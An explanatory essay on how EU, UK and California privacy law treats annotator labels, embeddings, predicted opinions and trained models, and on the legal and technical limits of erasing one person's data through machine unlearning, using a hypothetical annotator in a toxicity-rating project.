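The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes information that someone else supplied or that came from other people's data. UK law uses nearly the same definition. These laws protect Maria's ratings, or a model's predictions about her, only if they are personal data. In that case, the *controller*, meaning whoever decides why and how to use them, needs a legal ground for doing so, must tell Maria about the use, and must give her a copy if she asks.

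Information counts as personal data under the GDPR if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. Suppose a university team in Dublin holds the ratings Maria gave as annotator 4127. The GDPR applies to the team because it is based in the EU, even if Maria lives elsewhere.

### A recorded label

When Maria rates a comment "extremely toxic", the rating is information about the comment, but it is less clear whether it is also information about Maria. The closest precedent involves an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee, failed the exam four times and asked for his script. The institute refused because it said the script contained no personal data, and Ireland's data-protection commissioner agreed.

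In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled for Nowak, holding that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's exam answers were linked to him in all three ways. The examiner's comments related to Nowak because they assessed his work, and to the examiner because they expressed the examiner's opinion.

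Maria's rating resembles one of those comments, because it assesses someone else's text and shows what she thinks of it. If the writer is identifiable, the rating may be the writer's personal data too.

However, the court contrasted exams, which assess a particular person, with representative surveys, which seek information that is independent of any one respondent. A developer who only wants to know which comments are toxic could argue that annotators are more like survey respondents. That argument doesn't fit jury learning, which aims to predict individuals' opinions, and a later case largely undermines it for opinions of any kind.

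That case began when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the EU, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with random codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte. A lower court held that the regulator should have examined the comments' content, purpose and effect before deciding that they related to the people who wrote them. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU disagreed, saying that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are therefore "necessarily closely linked to that person".

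A toxicity rating fits this description well, but marking which photographs contain a traffic light hardly expresses a view. The court in the SRB case did not have to define an opinion, because both sides accepted that the comments were personal opinions. A record of someone's traffic-light labels might still relate to that worker by its content, since it shows how fast and accurately they worked.

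### Whether annotator 4127 is identifiable

Nowak's exam script carried only a candidate number, so the examiner could not tell whose it was. The CJEU considered this irrelevant because the institute could. The ruling could be read to mean that coded data is personal for everyone as long as somebody has the key, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued much the same in the SRB case.

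The CJEU rejected that argument. *Pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately, is personal for a holder only if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. A method doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach, since the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

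| Who has annotator 4127's ratings | How they could find out who she is | Is Maria identifiable to them? |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd-work platform | Its payment records | Yes |
| A research team with her platform ID | A web search for the ID, or the platform's records if it can lawfully get them | Probably |
| A company with new random IDs and no key | Other data that it can match to the ratings | Only if a match is realistic |
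| A colleague who downloads a public copy | Her remark about one bizarre comment | Yes |

The colleague is also a problem for the Dublin team. Under the ruling, data that looks impersonal can become personal, even for the controller, when the controller makes it available to someone who can identify the person. The team therefore can't defend a public release by pointing out that most people who download it won't know who annotator 4127 is. In an earlier case about a press release that did not name its subject, the court considered whether readers could use the internet to work out the name.

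The answer can also change over time. As AI-agent searches like the one Lermen and colleagues tested get cheaper, regulators will find it harder to accept that nobody is reasonably likely to try one.

A controller's duty to inform people does not depend on whether a recipient can identify them. The CJEU held that the SRB should have assessed this duty from its own point of view when it collected the comments. Since the SRB could identify the commenters, it had to tell them who might receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The ruling applied a regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. The Dublin team should therefore tell annotators who will receive their labels, even if it removes the annotators' names first.

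### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would have stated that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The Commission said this took account of the SRB ruling. EU data-protection authorities replied that it would narrow the definition further than the ruling had. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the authorities also expected controllers to look for loopholes.

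The Commission's proposal differed from the CJEU's ruling on shared data. Under the proposal, Maria's ratings would not become personal data for a company merely because a potential recipient could identify her. The CJEU's approach can make them personal data for both the company and the recipient then.

EU governments removed the amendment to the definition of personal data from a draft in February 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents them, kept the current definition in the negotiating position it announced on 21 October. The Council would instead add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

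Talks between the Council and the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament agrees on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament seems unlikely to be more permissive than the Council, since its civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR, according to a draft report described in Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) shows that a coalition was still appealing to lawmakers on 19 November. The existing definition of personal data, as interpreted by the CJEU, still applies for now.

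### An annotator embedding

Maria's embedding in a system like jury learning is a row of 32 numbers, and neither she nor the developer could say what any one of them means. The embedding is not an expression of her thinking, so the court's simpler test for opinions does not cover it. A developer who wanted to argue that data protection law does not apply to embeddings could cite an older case, *YS and Others* (2014).

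In that case, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official explained the proposed decision. The CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in the document, such as nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The court also said that people have a right to see their data so that they can check and correct it, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in this way. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, called this restriction wrong and contrary to the purpose of data protection.

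The developer could argue by analogy that Maria's labels are the facts and her embedding is the analysis, which she cannot check. But an embedding describes how one person tends to behave, whereas a legal analysis applies general rules to someone's situation. The embedding is closer to an examiner's assessment of a candidate, which the court treated as the candidate's data three years after *YS*. It can also be tested by running the model with Maria's row and comparing the results with her actual ratings. The row exists only to distinguish her from other annotators, so it probably relates to her by its purpose as well as its content.

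The numbers that represent a whole group, such as women, describe thousands of people and contain no information about Maria until the system combines them with her record.

Maria can be identified as easily from an embedding row marked 4127 as from a label marked 4127. Deleting the number may not make the row anonymous, because someone who knows a few of her ratings might still match it to her. No EU court appears to have ruled on whether an annotator embedding is personal data, but the general tests point fairly clearly towards treating it as such wherever the holder can link it to her.

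### A new prediction

The model predicts that Maria would rate the joke about communion wafers 3.6 out of 4. She has never seen the joke, so the 3.6 is an assessment of her, not her own opinion. That puts her in Nowak's position rather than the examiner's. The prediction concerns how she would judge something, which is enough to relate it to her. Under the GDPR, this kind of processing is *profiling*, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour.

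The legal test is much broader than Dwork's standard for a breach of privacy. By that standard, the prediction disclosed only the 1.7 points that depended on Maria's labels, but in law the full 3.6 relates to her. The 1.9 that a model would have predicted from her demographics alone also relates to her once someone attaches it to her record. A company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by proving that it worked out a customer's religion entirely from other people's data.

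A jury's verdict is less likely to be personal data, because it combines so many predictions that it usually reveals almost nothing about any one juror. But the moderator can inspect the individual predictions, which still relate to particular people.

### Sensitive facts that someone could deduce

The GDPR prohibits using data that reveals religion, political opinions and certain other sensitive facts, unless an exception applies. Someone might be able to deduce Maria's religion from her ratings, even though they do not state it.

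The leading case on deduction is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), often called *OT* after the official who brought it. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the CJEU held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, quotes the court as including data that reveals sensitive facts through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

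Applied literally, the court's ruling could make almost any label sensitive, because the court did not say how reliable a deduction has to be. A partner's name nearly establishes someone's sexual orientation, but one rating of a joke about communion wafers barely changes the odds that the annotator is Catholic.

Two later rulings suggest that an inference need not be certain, or even correct, to count as sensitive data. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU said that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is true. In 2024 it treated online orders for medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else. On that basis, a stored prediction that Maria is Catholic is probably sensitive data even if she is an atheist. A large set of labels that strongly indicates her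 religion may be too, but the same claim about a single rating would be much harder to justify.

Deleting the column that records annotators' religion is not enough if the model can still infer their religion. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, advises controllers to check whether their systems use proxies for sensitive facts, and notes that such inferences may be especially hard to remove from machine learning. A controller who can't remove them needs an exception, such as explicit consent. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would add another for developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards.

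### The whole model

In 2024 two regulators disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and turns the relations between them into weights, so in the authority's view the model no longer contains a record about anyone. The authority knew that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but doubted that this made the stored model personal data, partly because such attacks can take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. Developers still have to obey the GDPR when they train a model on personal data.

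The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a less categorical view that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Regulators have to assess this case by case, considering all the means the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

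The Hamburg thesis is somewhat persuasive for a general language model trained on billions of documents, one of which is a forum post by Maria. It does not fit jury learning, where each annotator has a row in a table so that the model can distinguish between them. The model's ordinary function is to supply information about individual annotators, so getting information about annotator 4127 doesn't require an elaborate attack.

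The Board's opinion states that models designed to provide personal data about people in their training set cannot be anonymous, and gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. A model trained to imitate one person's judgments seems no different in principle. The same reasoning applies to Orlikowski and colleagues' language model, even though it has no separate row for each annotator. The opinion does not bind courts, but it is a good guide to how regulators will approach a complaint.

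A prompted twin is simpler to classify because the interview in the prompt is personal data, whether or not the language model itself is. Jury learning is harder to classify once the developer has deleted the table and kept only the shared network. That network may well pass the Board's test, but the developer has to show that nobody can realistically recover the annotators' data from it.

The opinion also came nine months before the SRB ruling. A company that receives the full model with random row numbers, and has no realistic way to identify the annotators, can now argue that the model is not personal data in its hands. The Dublin team cannot make that argument about its own copy, because it can identify Maria.

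### When a predicted opinion is wrong

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and it lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Suppose Maria would find the joke about communion wafers harmless. The predicted 3.6 is then inaccurate if it is read as a statement of her opinion, but it is still an accurate record of what a model estimated.

*Nowak* partly supports the second reading. The CJEU said that a candidate cannot use data-protection law to correct wrong exam answers, because the answers are supposed to show what the candidate knew at the time. An examiner's comments are inaccurate if they don't record the examiner's actual evaluation, and a script is inaccurate if someone attached it to the wrong candidate. By analogy, Maria could demand a correction if the system stored the wrong number or used another annotator's embedding, but not just because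 the model misjudged her.

EU regulators took a similar view in their guidelines on profiling, which they revised in 2018. In their example, a medical system places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, because it only gave a probability. However, the patient may be entitled to add a statement to the record, such as one describing a more advanced test that gave a different result.

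But *Nowak* can also support the first reading, because the court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. Researchers who want to measure a model's error have to keep its wrong predictions, since correcting them would spoil the test. A company that consults Maria's twin instead of asking her wants to know what she thinks, so for that purpose a wrong answer is inaccurate. The CJEU applied the same principle in *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee whom a Hungarian register listed under the wrong gender. The court said that if the register collected the information to identify the person, the information should refer to the gender the person lived as. However, that case concerned something recorded as a fact, not an estimate.

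The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on whether a mistaken estimate of someone's politics is inaccurate data. The case closest to a predicted opinion is *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), in which the court was not asked that question. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and claimed compensation. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, although it need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

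The purpose-based reading seems better because it prevents a company from using a guess as a fact and then defending it as only a guess. It also gives controllers a reason to store predictions in a form that is hard to misread. The UK's data-protection regulator advises organisations to mark inferences as statistically informed guesses and to record which system made them. A company can defend a record that says "Predicted rating 3.6, typical error 0.6, based on labels from 2022", but not one that says "Maria finds this extremely toxic". The date matters because Maria may have changed her mind since 2022. Her old labels would still be an accurate record of what she thought then, but a company that uses them to predict her current opinions may be relying on data it should have updated.

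### California and the rest of the United States

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers predictions more explicitly than the GDPR. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself. The business does not have to reveal the trade secrets used to make them.

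If Maria lives in California, her embedding looks very much like part of such a profile, because it represents her attitudes to toxic comments. A single predicted rating that the system uses for one jury and then discards is less certain to count, since the law refers to inferences drawn to create a profile.

California's AB 1008, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This is much closer to the European Data Protection Board's view than to Hamburg's, because it depends on what a system can produce rather than whether anyone can find a readable record inside it. The law does not explain how a business should search a model for one person's information or correct it there.

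California's law defines personal information broadly but applies only to for-profit businesses that are above a certain size or trade heavily in personal information, so it generally does not cover a university that trains a model of its annotators. It also excludes information that a business has properly de-identified, if the business publicly commits not to re-identify it and binds recipients by contract.

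The United States has no general federal privacy law, only laws for particular sectors or uses, such as medical records held by doctors and insurers, or reports that employers and lenders buy about individuals. Many other states have general privacy laws, but most of them exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context. An annotator who was paid to rate the comments might therefore have no rights over the resulting model, while a customer whose survey answers trained a similar model would.

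## Erasing a person from a trained model

Maria no longer wants to be part of the toxicity project and asks the Dublin team to delete everything it has on her. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives her a right to erasure in Article 17. The team has to delete her personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies:

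- The team no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
- Maria withdraws her consent, and the team has no other legal ground for using the data.
- She objects, and the team has no overriding reason to continue. (If the purpose is direct marketing, her objection is enough.)
- The team used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the team to delete it.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

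If the team relied on Maria's consent, she only has to withdraw it. Universities often rely on their public task instead. She then has to object, and the team can argue that its reasons outweigh hers.

Even when a ground applies, the team can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics. Imperial College London's *Requests to destroy data* explains that the research exception is in the GDPR itself, and that EU countries can add exemptions from several other rights. The research exception applies only as far as erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Maria's 20 ratings are about 1/27,000 of the jury learning dataset, so deleting them would hardly affect the research. Deleting the data of one of the six annotators in the Brexit dataset would do much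 more damage. The exception is therefore easiest to claim for small datasets, whose annotators are also the easiest to identify.

A team might also object to a deletion because nobody could then reproduce its published results exactly. This is true of almost any deletion from a published dataset, so accepting the objection would leave annotators with very little right to erasure.

The right to erasure in Article 17 applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that computer scientists often assume the right covers models, although the question is still open. The French regulator CNIL considers in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that people can exercise their rights over any model that isn't anonymous. It also acknowledges that this is unusually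 difficult, and asks for "realistic and proportionate solutions".

### Labels, embeddings and copies

The team has Maria's stored labels and her annotator embedding, and her labels also influenced the shared weights. Other people may have copies of the data or the model, along with past predictions about her. Even without any of these, a model might make new predictions about her from other people's data.

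Deleting the stored labels is simple, but other figures in the dataset may still reveal them. Suppose five people rated a comment and the dataset gives their average as 2.2, so the ratings add up to 11. If Maria's rating is deleted and the other four are 1, 2, 2 and 3, hers must have been 3. The team therefore has to recalculate the averages. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) says that research on unlearning nearly always assumes no such links exist between the deleted and the remaining data, and it makes whoever manages the model responsible for removing them.

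What the team can delete from the model depends on how the developer built it.

| How the model represents Maria | What the team can delete | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or past labels in a prompt | The text | Nothing in the weights, unless they also learned from her data |
| A row in an embedding table | The row | Traces in the shared network |
| Her own output layer | The layer | Traces in the shared layers |
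| A completely separate model | The model | Nothing |
| An ID number in a fine-tuned language model | No separate part | Her influence on the weights |

Deleting the profile text removes most of a digital twin. Without the interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues' twins would be only about as accurate as models given demographics alone. A company would also have to delete any summaries of the text and any logs of prompts that contain it.

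Deleting Maria's row from jury learning's table stops the model from making predictions with her embedding, but this achieves little if her ratings still exist. Someone who has them could leave the shared network unchanged and fit a new row of 32 numbers to them, which takes far less computation than training the whole model.

The team should also delete any stored predictions about Maria, but it can't undo decisions that moderators have already made with them. If it published her data, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants their links and copies erased. Article 19 requires it to notify anyone it gave the data to directly, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Neither article lets the team remove a file from someone else's computer. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under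 GDPR*, CNIL suggests sending users updated versions of a model and says contracts can require them to use only these. That works for known users with a licence, but not for people who downloaded a model anonymously.

Old copies can also make a deletion more revealing. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's behaviour before and after unlearning to identify the data meant to be removed. With an embedding table, simply comparing the two versions is usually enough, because the row missing from the new one belongs to the person who left. Deleting several people's data at once makes it harder to tell who requested which deletion.

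### What it means for a model to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of Maria's ratings from the shared weights. Her ratings and everyone else's adjusted the same weights, so the developer can't find her contribution and subtract it. Researchers test unlearning by comparing the resulting model with one trained without her data.

Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full dataset, *F* the data to forget and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *R* of possible models,

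Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *R*] = Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ *F*) ∈ *R*]

The right-hand side describes retraining from scratch on *D* without *F*. Because training involves chance, the unlearned model doesn't have to equal any particular retrained model, but nobody should be able to tell statistically which procedure produced it. Approximate unlearning lets the two probabilities differ slightly, within limits set by ε and δ as in differential privacy.

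In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) would call this *untraining*, because it removes only the effect of training on particular examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing everything a model knows about a concept or behaviour, including what it learned from other examples. They add that a model trained with differential privacy needs no change to forget a single record. Forgetting all of Maria's ratings this way would require a privacy guarantee that covers them together.

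### Retraining and its substitutes

The simplest exact method is to retrain the model without Maria's data. This is often too expensive for a large language model, but many annotator models are small. Davani and colleagues' model with separate outputs took 22 minutes to train, so a team with a model of that size has little need for a more complex method. The team can also batch several erasure requests into one retraining run.

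Erasure is more of a problem for companies with large recommender systems. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose systems have millions of users. The leaders said that deletions reach the model only when the company retrains it, every week or month, and that retraining can take up to a day. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to a request, so a monthly schedule leaves little room for delay.

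*SISA*, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, reduces the computation needed to erase someone's data by limiting how much of the system that data affects. The developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contain that person's data, as *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the model after each. Retraining can then start from the version saved just before the slice containing Maria's data was added. The guarantee of deletion is as strong as with full retraining.

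How much retraining SISA avoids depends on how the developer divides the data. With ten shards and all of Maria's ratings in one of them, deleting her means retraining about a tenth of the system. If the developer had instead scattered individual ratings at random, her 20 ratings would be in about nine of the ten shards. Even when each person's data stays together, ten requests from randomly chosen annotators would affect six or seven shards on average. Accuracy may also suffer, because each model learns from only a tenth of the annotators. In the extreme case, every annotator has a separate model and deletion requires no retraining, but Davani and colleagues found that such models predicted individual labels less well. Developers also can't apply SISA to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way.

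Approximate methods change the finished model instead. Some estimate how the weights would have differed without the deleted data and adjust them to match. *Obliviate* (2026), a method for recommender systems, does this and also corrects the model's information about related users and items. It is up to three times faster than strong methods based on retraining. Other approximate methods train the model to get the deleted examples wrong, or add random noise to the weights and then train briefly on the remaining data. Some approximate methods have a mathematical guarantee, but only under assumptions that real models may not meet, and many have no guarantee.

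Most of these methods also need the data they are supposed to remove. A company may therefore keep Maria's ratings, often for months, until it has finished unlearning them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method called RELOAD that would let the company delete the ratings immediately and update the model later.

### Whether approximate methods remove data or hide it

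Recommender systems are probably the best available comparison for annotator models, because they also learn from many people's judgments and predict each person's. Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate methods for forgetting data on nine datasets. In one scenario, users wanted the system to forget their interactions with a sensitive category, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. The researchers counted how many of these users still had a sensitive item among their top 20 recommendations.

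The results varied widely. On grocery orders from the delivery company Instacart, one method failed, and with the other six, the share of users who still got sensitive recommendations was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than with retraining. On film ratings, all four methods that suited the model came within 1.5 points of retraining. In most experiments, at least one method matched retraining, but none was reliable across all tasks, and many got worse after repeated requests. Lubitzsch and colleagues estimate that companies need unlearning to be about a thousand times faster than retraining, and most of the methods were either too slow or not effective enough.

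On food reviews, the share of users who received sensitive recommendations was 18 percentage points lower after one unlearning method than after retraining. Unlearning is supposed to match retraining, so a gap this large suggests that the method suppressed certain recommendations as well as removing the effect of the deleted data. The benchmark counts the lower share as a success, and a user avoiding alcohol might also prefer it.

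Testing a model's recommendations can't show whether a person's data was removed or only hidden. In *Explain, Then Forget*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that leaves the recommender's weights unchanged. It estimates how much a forgotten click contributed to each recommendation, then lowers the scores of the affected items. They report that it is about as effective as full retraining, but everything the model learned from the click is still in its weights, so someone with a copy of the model could skip the adjustment.

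Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used existing methods to make image classifiers forget one category of image, then compared their internal representations with those of classifiers retrained without that category. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, retrained classifiers scored 0.800 against each other for images in that category. A method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on those images from 98.65% to zero and left accuracy on the others about the same, which is a success by the usual tests. But the resulting classifier scored only 0.517 against the retrained ones, lower than the 0.580 the original classifier scored before unlearning. The best unlearning method reached 0.630.

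Different representations don't prove that information remains, since a model can process the same images in more than one way. Yong and colleagues found better evidence when they trained the classifiers on a small sample of the forgotten images. The leftover differences made the forgotten category easier to recover. Forgetting a whole category is a far bigger change than forgetting 20 ratings, so the numbers probably don't apply to Maria. The warning about testing still applies to her, because Yong and colleagues also prove that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one and still differ from it internally.

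Hiding may be enough if nobody untrustworthy can get the weights. A filter that blocks questions about annotator 4127 protects Maria from moderators who can only query the model, but not from the team itself or from a thief who copies the model. Bogen and colleagues expect that filters won't satisfy laws that explicitly require removal. PPC Land reports that CNIL accepts robust filters when retraining would be disproportionate, but a team that can retrain its model in 22 minutes would struggle to argue that it is.

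### When other people's data still predicts her

Suppose the team retrains the model from scratch without any of Maria's data. This meets the definition of exact unlearning. Someone who knows Maria can still enter her demographics and ask how she would rate the joke about communion wafers, but the model now predicts 1.9 instead of 3.6. For Tom, an annotator whose opinions are typical of his group, the same procedure might change the prediction only from 2.0 to 1.9. The model would still predict his opinions almost as well as before, even though the team had erased his data as completely as Maria's.

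Erasure helps people with unusual opinions most. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research showing that models memorise unusual examples more strongly, because such examples can't be predicted from the rest of the data. Removing a typical person's data may hardly change the model.

The remaining predictions can be sensitive. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. When a user enters that person's address and demographics, the model correctly infers the person's health status.

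Article 17 of the GDPR gives Maria a right to have data that concerns her erased. Other annotators' ratings don't concern her, and neither do the general patterns that a model learns from them, so she can't demand their deletion. If the team applies those patterns to her and stores the result under her name, the prediction is new personal data. She can ask the team to erase it and object to further predictions, but the right doesn't cover the model's ability to make them. If a relative queries the model out of curiosity, Maria may not have a right to erase even the prediction, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

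Erasure removes the part of the prediction that came from Maria's own labels, so the right has some value even though the model can still predict her. She wants the predictions to stop altogether, but to guarantee that, the team would have to delete the data of everyone who resembles her, including people who are happy to take part.

Blocking predictions about Maria would be less drastic, but the team would have to keep her name or another identifier to recognise the requests it should block. CNIL prefers general rules to lists of blocked people. A system like jury learning could follow such a rule by making individual predictions only for annotators who still have an embedding, so it would need no record of those who left.

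### Orders to delete models and the European review

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy an entire model, a remedy called *algorithmic disgorgement*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that obtained or kept data improperly. In 2019 it reached settlements with Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from Facebook users to predict their personalities. The settlements required them to delete the data and anything derived from it, including algorithms.

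The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is closer to Maria's situation. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, including the models' shared weights.

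Destroying the model avoids having to prove that unlearning worked, although it doesn't remove copies that others already have. But the FTC uses it to punish misconduct, and Maria couldn't demand it merely because she had changed her mind. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a company to delete a whole model at one person's request. However, the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 says that regulators may require a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if this is proportionate.

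In 2025, thirty-two European data-protection authorities jointly reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests. The Board published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, based on answers from 764 organisations. The sample was not representative, since each authority chose whom to contact and many organisations didn't reply. Most of those that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

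The review found seven recurring problems. None is specific to AI, but several would affect Maria. Some organisations treated exceptions as automatic instead of assessing each request, which is a particular danger with the research exception. Others "anonymised" data instead of deleting it, but only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. Removing Maria's name and keeping her ratings under 4127 would be the same mistake. Half the authorities were also concerned about back-ups, which many organisations had no specific procedure for. If the Dublin team restored an old back-up without checking it against past requests, Maria's labels and embedding could return.

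Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations as part of the review. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Board's examples are far smaller. A Finnish parking company was fined €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. A Dutch company that ignored removal requests had to pay €6,000.

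## Consent and disclosure for annotators and research participants

Because erasure is often incomplete, it matters what people knew and agreed to before anyone modelled them. Near the end of the jury learning paper, Gordon and colleagues briefly discuss how a diverse jury may require private information about the jurors, such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover or link to a named person. They call the balance between jurors' privacy and the benefits of using their demographics an open question. For future work, they propose telling annotators that others may be able to recover their attributes, and exploring differential privacy as a way to prevent this.

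They also recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and put the interactive interface online, so that anyone can see how different juries would decide. This conflicts with the recommendations above, because the interface shows each juror's background and past labels next to the predicted rating. An unmodified public version would give strangers the details that need protection.

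If users could choose the jurors, they could work out individual predictions even from a system that showed only the jury's average. Suppose a jury of twelve that includes Maria gives an average rating of 2.10, and the same jury with Tom in her place gives 1.95. Multiplying the difference by twelve shows that the model predicts a rating 1.8 points higher for Maria than for Tom. Anyone who knows Tom's predicted rating can then calculate hers. A safer public version would draw jurors only at random from large groups.

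Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein, who co-wrote the paper, have since put a version of the first proposal into practice for digital twins. Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure for their interviews. They told participants that the data was hard to anonymise, and that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and infer more than was then possible. Participants gave their interviews in mid-2024, and the 2026 version of the study simulated them with Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist when they agreed.

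The second proposal, differential privacy, suits the shared network better than the predictions about individual jurors.

### Whether an annotator can validly agree

The GDPR requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Ethics boards usually ask researchers for something similar, even when the university has a different legal basis for using the data.

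Annotators who know that researchers will study their ratings can't be expected to guess that a model will predict their future ones. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for developers to answer about how they collected their labels. It recommends telling annotators before the task how the data will be stored and perhaps published, especially if it includes demographics. For an individualized prediction model, the notice also has to mention the predictions and who will see them. It has to state, too, that nobody knows how likely an attacker is to recover private attributes from the model.

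Consent also has to be specific, yet nobody can read in advance every question a model might answer for them. The GDPR's preamble still accepts consent to an area of research when scientists can't yet state the exact purpose, and patients who donate tissue for future studies agree on similar terms. But the area needs limits that a person can understand. Maria could agree to let a model predict how she would rate online comments for research on moderation, but agreeing to let it answer any question as her would be too broad.

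A twin can also take away the choice people have in an ordinary interview to decline a question. Park and colleagues instructed their AI interviewer not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons, but the twins produced answers to every survey item for all 1,052 participants. The participants had also answered those items themselves, but a later user could ask a twin about something the person would have declined to discuss.

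*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) reports a related objection from 19 qualitative researchers who tried to recreate their own past interviews with a language model. They were concerned, among other things, that such stand-ins take away participants' consent and agency. The models in the study worked from a short description of a participant, whereas someone can at least agree to have a twin. A developer could give that person back some control by letting them exclude topics. Maria might allow predictions about insults and threats but not about religion, and the system would then block predictions about religion. This would only restrict how people use the model, which might still contain information about her religion.

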